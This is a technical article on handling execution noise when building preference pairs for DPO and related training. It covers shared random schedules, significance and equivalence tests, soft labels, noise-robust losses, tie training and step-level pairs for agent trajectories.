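V_{\text{env}} = \operatorname{Var}_\omega\big(\mathbb{E}[S \mid \omega]\big), \qquad V_{\text{rest}} = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[\operatorname{Var}(S \mid \omega)\big], \qquad \lambda = \frac{V_{\text{env}}}{V_{\text{env}} + V_{\text{rest}}} .
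$$

The *luck share* λ is the fraction of the variance that the schedule explains. For two attempts by the same model at the same task,

$$
\operatorname{Var}(S_1 - S_2) = \operatorname{Var}(S_1) + \operatorname{Var}(S_2) - 2\operatorname{Cov}(S_1, S_2) .
$$

With separate schedules, the attempts are independent, so their covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is 2(*V*_env + *V*_rest). With a shared schedule, the attempts are independent only once ω is fixed. Their covariance comes entirely from ω and equals *V*_env, which reduces the variance of the difference to 2*V*_rest. Sharing the schedule therefore multiplies this variance by 1 − λ. If λ is one third, two shared runs are as informative as three separate ones, and if λ is one half, one shared run is as informative as two separate ones.

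#### What sharing does to a pair

The factor 1 − λ is exact when the schedule affects both attempts in the same way, but two candidates may respond differently. If an outage stops A but B never uses the failed service, sharing the outage removes no noise from the comparison. In general, the saving depends on the covariance between the two candidates' scores.

Suppose A and B both need a service that is down 20% of the time, and both fail whenever it is down. When it works, A passes 87.5% of its runs and B passes 62.5%, so their overall pass rates are still 70% and 50%. The table shows what happens when each is run once.

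| | Separate conditions | Shared conditions |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 35% | 26% |
| B wins | 15% | 6% |
| Tie | 50% | 68% |
| Flip rate without ties | 30% | 19% |
| Runs each for a test with 80% power | 90 | 56 |

Testing both candidates under the same schedule of outages makes the labels more accurate, since an outage that stops only A can no longer make B win. It also yields fewer labels, because every shared outage is a tie. A developer who repeats the comparison should draw a new shared schedule for each round, since reusing one would show only which candidate is better under that particular set of outages.

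Setting the same random seed also isn't enough to give two candidates the same conditions, because an extra tool call by one candidate shifts all of its later random draws. Sakib's simulator instead ties each draw to an event, identified by the tool, the resource and how many times the agent has used them. A given event then gets the same draw in every attempt, whatever else the agent does.

#### Does it improve training?

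Sakib tested the idea by training a model with 2 billion parameters to handle customer requests in a simulated back office. Training used group-relative reinforcement learning, which samples several attempts at each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A quarter of eligible tool calls had a fault. The luck share rose from between 0.33 and 0.38 at the start of training to between 0.44 and 0.53 at the end.

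Under tool faults, models trained with shared schedules succeeded on 66.8% of the final noisy tests, compared with 61.8% for those trained with separate schedules. The average difference was 5.1 percentage points before rounding, with differences of 4.0, 1.0 and 10.2 points in the three pairs of training runs. However, the results met neither of the learning criteria that Sakib had registered in advance. Each required success averaged over training to be at least 0.03 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, and higher in all three pairs of runs. Under tool faults, the average difference was 0.037, but the difference in one pair was −0.002. In a separate experiment, where the grader wrongly failed 10% of correct results, the average difference was only 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to 0.033. Sharing schedules probably helped somewhat under tool faults, but three pairs of runs are too few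 to establish by how much.

The ties in the A and B example also appeared in training. Under tool faults, 52–54% of the groups with a shared schedule had identical scores, compared with about 13% of the other groups. This training method can't learn from a group with identical scores. When the grader made mistakes, sharing those mistakes across attempts removed false differences in score. Among groups of eight attempts that were all correct, 55.8% had different scores when the grader's errors were independent, and none did when the attempts shared them.

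The variance calculation also applies to preference pairs, because it concerns the difference between two scores and doesn't depend on how the model trains. The training results apply less well, because the scores directly scale the update in group-relative learning, whereas DPO uses them only to choose a label. In Sakib's example of group-relative learning, sharing conditions reduces the variance of the score differences by 9% but more than doubles the variance of the update. A developer who builds pairs can also rerun a tied pair under a new schedule before training. No one appears to have compared DPO models trained on pairs run under shared conditions with those trained on pairs run under separate conditions.

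#### An acceptance rule with shared conditions

In *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems*, Alagharu, Pu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent write algorithms for problems such as choosing whom to immunise in an epidemic. In each round, they ran the new algorithm and the current best one on the same simulated outcomes and computed the difference for each outcome. The new algorithm replaced the old one if the average difference exceeded one standard error.

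An equally good algorithm would pass about 16% of the time, by a normal approximation. That is tolerable in a search, where swapping one algorithm for an equal one does little harm. The rule also re-runs the current best algorithm with a fresh seed each round, so an algorithm can't stay in first place because of an old lucky score, as it can in *Raven*.

A threshold of one standard error is too lenient for labelling pairs. Either candidate can lead by chance, so about 32% of equal pairs would get a label. In the earlier example of 10,000 pairs, where 2,000 have a real difference and the usual threshold has 50% power, this rule would keep about 1,660 of the real differences and 2,540 of the equal pairs. This means 60% of the pairs in the training set would have no real difference. The rule makes more sense as a quick first screen to decide which pairs get further runs.

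### Letting a language model decide

A developer might let an AI agent choose each run. In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) tested how well language models make this choice. Each model had 60 measurements, in 15 rounds of four, to find the best of 160,000 candidates in a simulated laboratory. A measurement returned the candidate's true value plus noise of about 7%, and the model could measure a new candidate or repeat an earlier one. At the end, the model named one candidate. The table covers a computer-generated set of candidates and GB1, a real protein dataset with disguised names. The best possible value is 8.76 in both.

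| | Generated: share re-tested | Generated: final pick | GB1: share re-tested | GB1: final pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 7.70 | 92% | 1.12 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 91% | 7.76 | 96% | 0.84 |
| Opus 4.7 | 75% | 7.62 | 63% | 4.78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 7.67 | 19% | 6.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 7.69 | 11% | 4.90 |
| Simple scripted rule | 24% | 7.87 | 1% | 6.09 |

The scripted rule tries small changes to its best candidate so far and re-tests that candidate a fixed number of times per round. Karim and Keon tuned this number for each dataset after the runs. On the generated set, the rule beat all five models.

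The models failed for different reasons. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Opus 4.7 re-tested heavily because they ran short of new candidates worth trying. On GB1, DeepSeek V3.1 measured an average of only 2.4 different candidates per campaign. When Karim and Keon gave DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash a list of ten promising untried candidates, the models' final picks on GB1 improved by more than three points. A running summary of past measurements barely changed how much the models re-tested.

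Gemini 3.1 Pro explored about as well as the scripted rule on the generated set, but in 78% of campaigns its final pick had been measured only once. Replaying its campaigns with the last round spent re-testing its top three candidates recovered about 23% of what it had lost by choosing the wrong one. By then it had measured dozens of candidates only once, too many for four re-tests to sort out.

The best shares of re-testing in these campaigns won't transfer to a preference dataset, because the campaigns looked for one excellent candidate and a dataset needs thousands of reliable comparisons. The reason the shares vary still applies, which is that re-testing helps more when the gaps between candidates are small relative to the noise. On the generated set, the ten best candidates lay within 0.32 standard deviations of the noise, and the scripted rule did best with one re-test per round. On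 GB1, they were spread over 2.95 standard deviations, and re-testing helped only when the noise was about eight times as large.

A developer can measure this ratio before spending the rest of the budget. Twenty prompts with four candidates each and five runs per candidate take 400 runs, or about 3% of the 12,000. The variation between runs of the same candidate gives the noise. The variation between the candidates' averages, minus a fifth of the noise variance, gives the spread of their expected scores. If the spread is several times the noise, single runs will order most pairs correctly. If the spread is much smaller than the noise, the developer will need more runs per candidate or more varied candidates.

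## Should uncertain pairs be dropped, down-weighted or kept?

The simplest way to handle a pair that fails a significance test is to drop it, but this shifts the training set toward tasks with less noisy scores. Suppose the better candidate in every pair has a true lead of 0.1, but scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.05 on quiet tasks and 0.2 on noisy ones. With ten runs per candidate and normally distributed noise, about 99% of the quiet pairs pass a two-sided test at the 0.05 level, compared with about 20% of the noisy pairs. A dataset that began with equal numbers of both ends up with about five quiet pairs for every noisy one.

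The filter removes close comparisons in the same way. On a single task, a lead of two standard deviations passes 99% of the time, while a lead of half a standard deviation passes 20% of the time. The surviving pairs come mostly from large differences on tasks with little noise, and the model could probably order many of those already.

The harm from dropping uncertain pairs depends on how much the model would have learned from them. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, argue that models learn very little from many prompts. They define a prompt's *preference variance* as the variance, across pairs of sampled responses, of the probability that one response beats the other. This variance is near zero when the responses are about equally good, because every probability is near one half, and it approaches its maximum of 0.25 when every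 pair has a clear winner. They prove that the size of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of this variance, so reducing the variance to an eighth halves the upper bound.

In experiments, training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest preference variance gave better results than training on the whole dataset. These experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem, because the theorem uses the model's own implicit rewards, which are all zero when training starts. Taken literally, it would imply a gradient of zero at that point, even though every labelled pair has a weight of one half.

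A developer who computes preference variance from execution scores has to remove the noise first. After one run each, eight identical candidates that pass half the time produce, on average, as many apparent winners as eight candidates that are each equally likely to always pass or always fail. Without this correction, selecting for high variance would favour the noisiest prompts. The finding therefore supports dropping prompts whose candidates really are about equal, but not dropping pairs only because their difference is hard to measure.

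### Weighting pairs by the score gap

A developer can also keep every pair and train less on the doubtful ones. *ScoreFlow* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called Score-DPO, which samples pairs for training with probability proportional to the cube of the score gap. On mathematics and code, each score was an average of three evaluations, so if each evaluation is a pass or a fail, the possible gaps are 1/3, 2/3 and 1. A pair with a gap of 1/3 is then sampled 1/27 as often as a pair with a gap of 1, and a pair with a gap of 2/3 is sampled 8/27 as often.

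Candidates A and B from the running example have pass rates of 70% and 50%. With three runs each, weighting each pair by the cube of the observed gap reduces the share of the weight on reversed labels from 24% to 14%. Ten runs each would achieve about the same without weighting. Weighting also puts most of the weight on a few pairs, which reduces the effective sample size, by the usual formula, to about a third of the number of pairs.

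Score-DPO also puts the scores into the loss. If *s_w* and *s_l* are the scores of the chosen and rejected workflows, the loss is

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{Score-DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{P^*}\Big[\log \sigma\big(s_w\,\beta h_\theta(x,y_w) - (1-s_l)\,\beta h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big], \qquad P^* \propto (s_w-s_l)^3 .
$$

When the winner scores 1 and the loser 0, this is the ordinary DPO loss. When they score 1/3 and 0, each step lowers the loser's log-probability three times as strongly as it raises the winner's. When they score 1 and 2/3, each step raises the winner's three times as strongly as it lowers the loser's. The loss can therefore treat a pair of good workflows differently from a pair of bad ones, which ordinary DPO can't do. However, it loses part of DPO's justification, because the *Z* term in DPO's derivation cancels only when both rewards have the same coefficient, and here the coefficients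 are equal only if the two scores add up to 1.

In the same pipeline, replacing DPO with Score-DPO raised the solve rate from 60.4% to 64.4% on MATH and from 91.7% to 94.6% on GSM8K, two sets of mathematics problems. It added about two points on three other benchmarks and nothing on HumanEval, where both methods reached 95.9%. Wang, Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to better handling of errors in the scores. The comparison with DPO can't confirm this, because Score-DPO also gives the model new information about how large each difference in score is. One way to test the explanation would be to repeat the comparison with every workflow scored over 50 runs. If noise was the main problem, most of the advantage should disappear.

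#### Why the cube matters

In theory, weighting pairs by their score gap initially pushes the model towards the candidate with the higher expected score. At the start of training, every pair has the same gradient weight of one half. If the developer samples pairs in proportion to the gap, the average push towards A over B is therefore proportional to the average of *s_A* − *s_B*, which equals the difference between their expected scores. This holds however noisy the runs are, even if the worse candidate wins more often.

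Cubing the gap loses this property. Suppose candidate S always scores 0.5, and candidate J scores 1 on 20% of its runs and 0.3 on the rest, for an average of 0.44. S wins 80% of single-run comparisons, each by 0.2, and J wins 20%, each by 0.5. With weights proportional to the gap, S gets a total of 0.16 and J gets 0.10, so the better candidate gets more weight. With cubed gaps, S gets 0.0064 and J gets 0.025, almost four times as much. A developer whose candidates occasionally score far above their usual level should therefore use the plain gap, or average more runs before cubing. This calculation covers only the sampling, not the scores inside the loss.

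### Soft labels

A *soft label* replaces "A is better" with a probability such as 0.7. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compares two ways to train on one. Let *p̂* be the estimated probability that the first candidate beats the second, and *m* the margin in favour of the first. *Conservative DPO* mixes the losses for the two possible labels:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{cons}} = -\,\hat p\,\log\sigma(m) - (1-\hat p)\,\log\sigma(-m) .
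$$

Conservative DPO's gradient weight on a pair is *p̂* − σ(*m*), so the gradient reaches zero when the model's probability, σ(*m*), equals the label, *p̂*. For a label of 0.7, that happens at a margin *m* of 0.85. Ordinary DPO would reach the same margin from copies of the pair labelled in a 7-to-3 ratio, but conservative DPO needs only one copy.

The paper's own method, *geometric averaging*, shrinks the margin inside the loss:

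$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{geo}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,m\big) .
$$

The table shows the gradient weight for each loss at the start of training and after the margin has grown to 2. A negative weight pushes the margin back down.

| Soft label | Start: DPO | Start: conservative | Start: geometric | Margin 2: DPO | Margin 2: conservative | Margin 2: geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | −0.38 | 0 |
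| 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.18 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

At the start of training, the two soft-label losses are identical, and both give doubtful pairs less weight than DPO does. As training continues, conservative DPO shrinks an overconfident margin back to its target, while geometric averaging never reverses a preference and keeps widening the margin of any pair whose label is above 0.5. A pair with a label of exactly 0.5 has no effect under geometric averaging, but conservative DPO uses it to keep the two candidates at their original odds.

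The paper argues that conservative DPO models preferences accurately but can generate worse outputs. In a simulation with 100 possible actions, the training data had two peaks, one at a low reward. Conservative DPO reproduced the preferences well, but its most probable action was in the low-reward region. DPO and geometric averaging put probability in the high-reward region. Geometric averaging also did better with real language models, especially when most labels were only moderately confident. Those labels came from another language model's judgements, so the result may not carry over to execution scores. Conservative DPO's finite target is also more useful when each pair appears only once and nothing else limits its margin.

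#### Two probabilities that are easy to confuse

Repeated runs can supply *p̂*, but the developer has to decide which probability it should estimate. Suppose A passes 7 of 10 runs and B passes 5. Comparing every run of A with every run of B gives A 35 wins, B 15 wins and 50 ties, so A wins 70% of the comparisons that aren't ties. This percentage estimates how often A wins such a comparison, and more runs won't move it towards 100%.

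The other candidate for *p̂* is the probability that A has the higher pass rate. If every pass rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely beforehand, this probability is 81% after the ten runs. It would be about 99.8% if A had passed 70 of 100 runs and B had passed 50 of 100. It reflects doubt about the label, which more runs reduce.

The win rate fits the Bradley–Terry model and gives DPO a measure of the gap between candidates, but it favours candidates that win often over those with a high average score. The probability that a candidate has the higher expected score avoids this bias, but it pushes the model towards extreme margins as runs accumulate. This probability is the safer choice for workflows that sometimes do very well and sometimes fail, while the win rate is better for candidates with similar noise because it stays moderate when the difference between them is small.

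Small samples make either estimate unreliable. With one run each, a pass for A and a fail for B give A a 100% win rate. The Bayesian calculation gives 83%, which is still too high, because such a label is right only 70% of the time for candidates as close as A and B. A pilot study of how much pass rates vary between candidates would give the Bayesian calculation a more realistic starting assumption.

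### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

If a developer knows how often labels are wrong, it is possible to design a loss that cancels the errors on average. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every label has the same probability η of being reversed, with η below one half. Write ℓ(*m*) = −log σ(*m*) for the DPO loss on a correct label, so that ℓ(−*m*) is the loss on the reversed one. The corrected loss *L̂* should equal ℓ(*m*) when averaged over the flips, whichever candidate is the true winner:

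$$
(1-\eta)\,\hat L(m) + \eta\,\hat L(-m) = \ell(m), \qquad (1-\eta)\,\hat L(-m) + \eta\,\hat L(m) = \ell(-m) .
$$

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − η and the second by η, then subtracting, removes *L̂*(−*m*) and leaves

$$
\hat L(m) = \frac{(1-\eta)\,\ell(m) - \eta\,\ell(-m)}{1-2\eta} .
$$

With a flip rate of 0.3, the loss is 1.75 ℓ(*m*) − 0.75 ℓ(−*m*), where ℓ(*m*) is the loss for the recorded label and ℓ(−*m*) is the loss for the opposite label. Over 70 correct labels and 30 reversed ones, the average coefficient is 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1 for the loss on the correct label and −0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 1.75 = 0 for the loss on the incorrect one. The average therefore equals the DPO loss on clean labels.

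In a simplified model, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove an error bound for the correction that grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η), where η is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 0.3, the bound is 2.5 times as large as with clean labels, so matching the clean-label bound takes 6.25 times as many pairs.

The correction also worsens an existing problem when each pair has only one label. Robust DPO's gradient weight is DPO's weight plus η/(1 − 2η), so at a flip rate of η = 0.3 it never falls below 0.75. Ordinary DPO's updates shrink as the margin grows, but robust DPO's stay at nearly full strength. If the label is wrong, these updates go in the wrong direction, and the method relies on other pairs to cancel them.

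#### Why one flip rate doesn't fit execution noise

Under execution noise, the flip rate varies from pair to pair. Suppose a developer applies robust DPO with η = 0.3 to pairs whose true flip rates are 14%, 30% and 44%, as in the earlier single-run examples.

The single rate corrects the 30% pairs as intended, but it overcorrects the easy 14% pairs and undercorrects the hard 44% pairs. For the 14% pairs, the average loss is 1.4 ℓ(*m*) − 0.4 ℓ(−*m*), which has no minimum, so the margin would keep growing however many times the comparison was repeated. For the 44% pairs, the average loss is 0.65 ℓ(*m*) + 0.35 ℓ(−*m*), and the margin settles at 0.62.

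Robust DPO corrects for uniform label flips, and it can do better or worse than plain DPO when the flips are not uniform. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) reversed labels according to features of the responses, such as their length and their probability under the model, and trained a model with 1 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback, robust DPO had a lower win rate than plain DPO at every noise level, for example 57.85% against 64.70% when 30% of labels were reversed. On HH_Golden, its win rate was much higher than plain DPO's at every noise level above zero, for example 58.10% against 21.05% when 30% were reversed.

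Other methods for noisy labels have the same weakness. Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, compared several of them using label flips that depended on length. Dr.DPO, which is designed to resist noise, fell below plain DPO once 20% of the labels were reversed. Their own method shifts the model's parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the average margin, then gives less weight to the pairs whose margins shrink the most. It held up better and doesn't estimate a flip rate, but its weights are based on the model's behaviour and not on repeated runs, which a developer could use to measure the noise directly.

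### A flip rate for each pair

Xu and colleagues give pair *i* its own flip rate η*ᵢ* and use the loss

$$
\mathcal{L}_i = -\log\big[(1-\eta_i)\,\sigma(m) + \eta_i\,\sigma(-m)\big] .
$$

The expression in brackets is the probability of the observed label if the model is right about the candidates and the label flips with probability ηᵢ. A pair with a flip rate of zero gets the DPO loss. At a flip rate of one half, the loss is constant, so the pair has no effect. Above one half, the gradient changes sign and the model learns from the opposite label.

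The table compares the gradient weights of four losses at a flip rate of 0.3. The margin is negative when the model ranks the pair in the opposite order from the label.

| Loss | Margin −2 | Margin 0 | Margin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 |
| Conservative DPO, label 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Robust DPO | 1.63 | 1.25 | 0.87 |
| Xu and colleagues | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.06 |

Xu and colleagues' loss function removes most of the extra weight that DPO gives to labels that contradict what the model has learned from other pairs. Such a label gets a weight of 0.12, about twice that of a label that agrees, and the weight falls towards zero as the contradiction becomes stronger. This protects the model from a few unlucky runs, but it also makes the model slower to correct confident mistakes.

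Xu and colleagues designed their method to estimate each pair's flip rate from the responses' lengths, the probability the model assigns them, and their implicit rewards. In the tests with reversed labels, it used only the lengths. With 40% of labels reversed, the resulting model ordered 70.8% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly, compared with 51.9% for DPO. The test still suited the method well, because the simulation reversed a label whenever a formula based on the responses exceeded a threshold. A model could therefore learn to recognise many of the wrong labels and correct them. Labels that are wrong because of luck during execution can't be recognised from a program's text, so a developer can estimate how likely a label is to be wrong but can't identify which ones are.

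The runs themselves are a better guide to the flip rate than the text. The developer can estimate it for each pair by shrinking the measured gap to allow for the winner's curse, then dividing it by its standard error. For pass-or-fail runs, the flip rate is one minus the Bayesian probability that the leader is really better. No one appears to have tested this loss with flip rates calculated from repeated runs, although the developer already has the numbers needed.

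#### The 2026 unbiased loss

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, propose a loss that looks different:

$$
\mathcal{L}_{\text{UDPO}} = -\log\frac{e^{m}+a}{e^{m}+1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta} .
$$

Multiplying the fraction by 1 − η gives (1 − η)σ(*m*) + ησ(−*m*), so the new loss equals the loss of Xu and colleagues with the same flip rate for every pair, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues had written down the same loss in 2024, but its average over the flips is not the clean DPO loss, so they developed robust DPO instead.

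The two papers use "unbiased" differently. Wang, Liu and colleagues assume that the true preference is certain, so one output would win every comparison if nobody made mistakes. They then prove that minimizing their loss recovers this preference even if the developer sets the flip rate too high. Robust DPO lacks this tolerance. But the assumption also removes any limit on the margin. In the running example, A wins 70% of decisive comparisons. With η = 0.3, errors alone would account for all of B's wins, so the loss pushes the margin toward infinity, whereas ordinary DPO would stop at 0.85. An unlimited margin is acceptable if only the order matters, but it no longer shows that the gap was modest.

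Setting the flip rate η high enough for every pair also fails, because nearly equal candidates have flip rates close to one half. As η approaches one half, the loss becomes constant and the model learns nothing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two small models on two datasets, with 0%, 20% and 40% of the labels reversed at random. For the larger model, the average win rate against the starting model was 71.4% with DPO, 70.7% with conservative DPO, 84.7% with robust DPO and 85.9% with the unbiased loss. Less overfitting, rather than the correction for flipped labels, could explain most of the gain. On the summarisation dataset without added noise, DPO reached 72.2%, the unbiased loss 86.3%, and the finite-margin loss of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, which doesn't model flips, 86.5%. A developer who tries a corrected loss should therefore also compare it with the finite-margin loss.

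### When caution costs performance

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, start from a soft label *q* and assume that it may be wrong. Their method, DPO-PRO, trains on the least favourable label in the range

$$
q \pm \sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)},
$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where ρ sets how cautious the method is. The least favourable label is the one that most contradicts the model's current preference. For *q* = 0.7 and ρ = 0.1, the range is 0.555 to 0.845. Once the model prefers the first candidate, training uses 0.555, so the margin stops at 0.22 instead of 0.85. If *q* is below about 0.65, the range includes one half, and the method holds the margin at zero as if the candidates were equal.

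This rule has a convenient reading for repeated runs. The standard error of a win rate measured in *n* independent comparisons is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*), so setting ρ to 1/*n* makes the range one standard error either way. A value of 0.1 corresponds to ten comparisons. Kim and colleagues instead tried several fixed values, with these win rates on UltraFeedback:

| Method | No added noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
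|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 43.8% | 36.2% | 27.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 43.2% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 41.7% | 33.3% | 29.0% |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 40.3% | 33.5% | 28.0% |

DPO-PRO trails at the two lower noise levels and leads only at 60%, where most labels are wrong and a method that learns less from them clearly has an advantage. Execution labels are rarely that bad, except when risky candidates beat steadier, better ones, so the first two columns are more relevant.

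DPO-PRO's results were more favourable on a task with little data and vague goals. Kim and colleagues had a language model write scoring rules that decide which mothers in a simulated health programme receive a call. A judge model compared each pair of rules ten times, and the average became the soft label. Every version of DPO-PRO beat DPO when measured by rules that people had designed, with and without added noise. Even plain DPO did better with added noise, which suggests that it had been overfitting the original labels. Caution is therefore most useful when prompts are few and each label is doubtful, and it may worsen results for a developer with thousands of fairly reliable pairs.

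### Keeping pairs as ties

A pair of equally good candidates can be useful if the model learns that they are equal. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) add such pairs to the training set, pick the "chosen" candidate at random, and leave the DPO loss ℓ unchanged. Averaged over both labels, the loss on a tie is ½ℓ(*m*) + ½ℓ(−*m*), which is smallest when the margin *m* is zero.

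This *tie training* is meant to stop the model relying on features that merely accompany quality. Suppose fast programs in the training set also tend to have short variable names. DPO will teach the model to prefer short names as well as speed. Training on a tie between two equally fast programs, one with short names and one with long names, weakens the preference for short names without changing the preference for speed. In a linear approximation, if a quarter of the data are ties and the irrelevant features vary five times as much in them as in ordinary pairs, the weight on those features falls to at most 37.5% of its previous value.

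Moya and colleagues tested this on made-up hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while details such as building age and lobby size only correlated with quality during training.

| Test | Ordinary DPO | With ties |
|---|---|---|
| Same correlations as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Correlations removed | 74% | 83% |
| Correlations reversed | 64% | 87% |

The ties can be approximate, but their labels must be random, since always choosing the same side would teach the model a false preference. An execution pipeline that marks the candidate with the better observed result as chosen produces random labels only if noise is equally likely to put either candidate ahead. It is safer to include each tie twice, once with each candidate as chosen. A soft label of 0.5 in conservative DPO gives the same loss.

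Training on ties also has drawbacks. It keeps the model close to the reference model, and in the translation experiment of Chen and colleagues, adding the closest pairs made the results worse. A tie can also be wrong if the score misses a real difference. If two patches pass every test but one has a fault that the tests miss, training on them as a tie teaches the model to be indifferent to that fault.

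#### Not shown to differ, or shown to be equal?

Moya and colleagues describe finding ties at scale as an open problem. A significance test can leave many pairs undecided, but most of them may not be ties. With ten runs each, Fisher's test leaves about 95% of pairs like A and B undecided, and treating those as ties would teach the model that a 20-point difference doesn't matter.

To show that two candidates are practically equal, a developer needs an *equivalence test*. The developer usually chooses the largest difference that is too small to matter, such as 10 points, and then runs two one-sided tests. One tests the hypothesis that A leads by 10 points or more, and the other tests the hypothesis that B does. If the developer rejects both hypotheses at the 0.05 level, the pair counts as equal. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −10 and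 10 points.

Suppose one candidate passes 61 of 100 runs and the other passes 59. The interval for the difference in their pass rates runs from about −9 to 13 points, so with a 10-point limit the pair is undecided, even though the candidates look almost identical. If they pass 305 and 295 of 500 runs instead, the interval runs from about −3 to 7 points and the pair is a tie. When both candidates truly pass 60% of their runs, an equivalence test with a 10-point limit needs about 410 runs of each to detect the tie 80% of the time. With a 20-point limit, it needs about 100. Ten runs of each are never enough at such pass rates, because the interval extends about 36 points on either side of the measured difference.

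Proving that two agent workflows perform equally well usually takes more effort than the tie is worth, but it can be easy for programs timed on a quiet machine. Suppose two programs average 100.0 and 100.2 milliseconds over 50 timings each, with a standard deviation of 0.4 milliseconds. The 90% interval for the difference is roughly 0.07 to 0.33 milliseconds. The difference is statistically significant but well below 1%, so a developer who ignores speedups smaller than 1% can use the pair as a tie.

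Pairs that pass neither test need to be soft-labelled, run again or dropped. If the developer has enough runs to estimate the probability reasonably well, a soft label keeps noisy tasks in the training set without treating the preference as certain. With only one or two runs, the estimate would come mainly from the starting assumption, so it is more sensible to drop the pair or run it again.

### Comparing ways to build pairs

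None of these experiments compared dropping, weighting and correcting on the same execution results. A fair comparison would give every method the same candidates and the same number of runs, tune β separately for each, and repeat training with several seeds.

Cieślak and Łubiński studied a different choice, namely how to combine two requirements when scoring candidates. In their engine task, a candidate must be feasible, which an exact oracle can check, and meet a second requirement. In a first round with 1,600 pairs, DPO raised the share of feasible candidates from 26% to 87% and the share that met both requirements from 2.6% to 9.5%. Their matched study, with 4,000 pairs and two model sizes, compared summing the two requirements' scores with applying a hard gate.

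| Share of failed candidates that were feasible | Sum | Hard gate |
|---|---|---|
| Model with 1.5 billion parameters | 97.0% | 91.6% |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 98.4% | 95.3% |

These shares show that, under either rule, feasibility would separate few of the candidates in the next round, so almost every comparison would depend on the second requirement. If that requirement is noisier to measure than feasibility, more of the new pairs will be uncertain, and a filter that kept most pairs in the first round could discard most pairs in the next. The shares describe only the failures, so they don't show which rule trains the better model.

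## What if the candidate is an agent's trajectory that cannot be run again?

A developer can run a program or a workflow many times and average out the effect of luck. An agent's *trajectory* is the record of one attempt at a task, with every action the agent took and every reply it got from a tool, a website or a user. Scoring the record again gives the same score, and running the agent again produces a different trajectory, so the luck of the original attempt is part of the candidate and can't be averaged out.

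Suppose an agent that repairs software makes one decision, whether to read the failing test before changing any code or start editing straight away. The outcome also depends on chance, because a tool may time out and the model's wording varies between attempts. The agent succeeds in 70% of attempts if it reads first and 50% if it edits straight away, the same pass rates as candidates A and B. From 100 attempts of each kind, the developer expects 120 successes and 80 failures, and pairs a random success with a random failure.

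| Chosen attempt | Rejected attempt | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Read first | Edited straight away | 36% |
| Edited straight away | Read first | 16% |
| Same choice in both | Same choice in both | 48% |

In 16% of the pairs, the poorer choice led to success by chance and the better one led to failure. Among the pairs that compare the two choices, the flip rate is 30%, the same as for single runs of A and B. Rerunning A and B lowered that rate, but new attempts here only add more pairs with the same rate.

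### What DPO does with a whole trajectory

Write a trajectory as τ = (*a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂, …, *a*_T), where the *a*'s are the agent's actions and the *o*'s are the replies. Let *c*_t be everything that came before action *t*. The probability of the trajectory is the model's probability of each action multiplied by the environment's probability of each reply. The replies have the same probability whichever model is acting, so they cancel in DPO's log-ratio:

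$$
h_\theta(x,\tau) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid c_t)} .
$$

A lucky reply from the environment therefore affects the label but has no term of its own in the loss, so the actions get all the credit. If one bad action makes a 30-action attempt fail, DPO also pushes down the probability of the other 29.

The developer has to leave the text of the replies out of this sum. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, warns against including such text in supervised training too, because a model that learns to predict tool results starts inventing them.

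When two attempts share their first 20 steps, the terms for those steps are identical in both sums and cancel in the DPO margin, so only the actions after the split affect the loss. *Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ji, Ma and colleagues, 2025) writes step-level DPO in this form, with a winning and a losing continuation from the same state. This keeps DPO from penalizing the shared steps, but one lucky continuation can still decide the label.

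### Returning to a shared state

To average out that luck, the developer can make the action the candidate:

1. Pick a step in a recorded attempt and restore the state just before it.
2. Take the recorded action, let the agent carry on to the end, and note the result.
3. Restore the state and repeat until there are *n* results.
4. Do the same for an alternative action.
5. Compare the two success rates with the tests already described for pass-or-fail runs.
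6. If the difference is clear, make a pair from the two actions, with the shared history as the prompt.

The developer can now estimate the success rates of reading first and editing straight away as closely as the budget allows. With ten continuations of each, the developer could rank them as reliably as A and B with ten runs each. Where the environment allows it, giving both actions the same later tool faults removes some of the noise.

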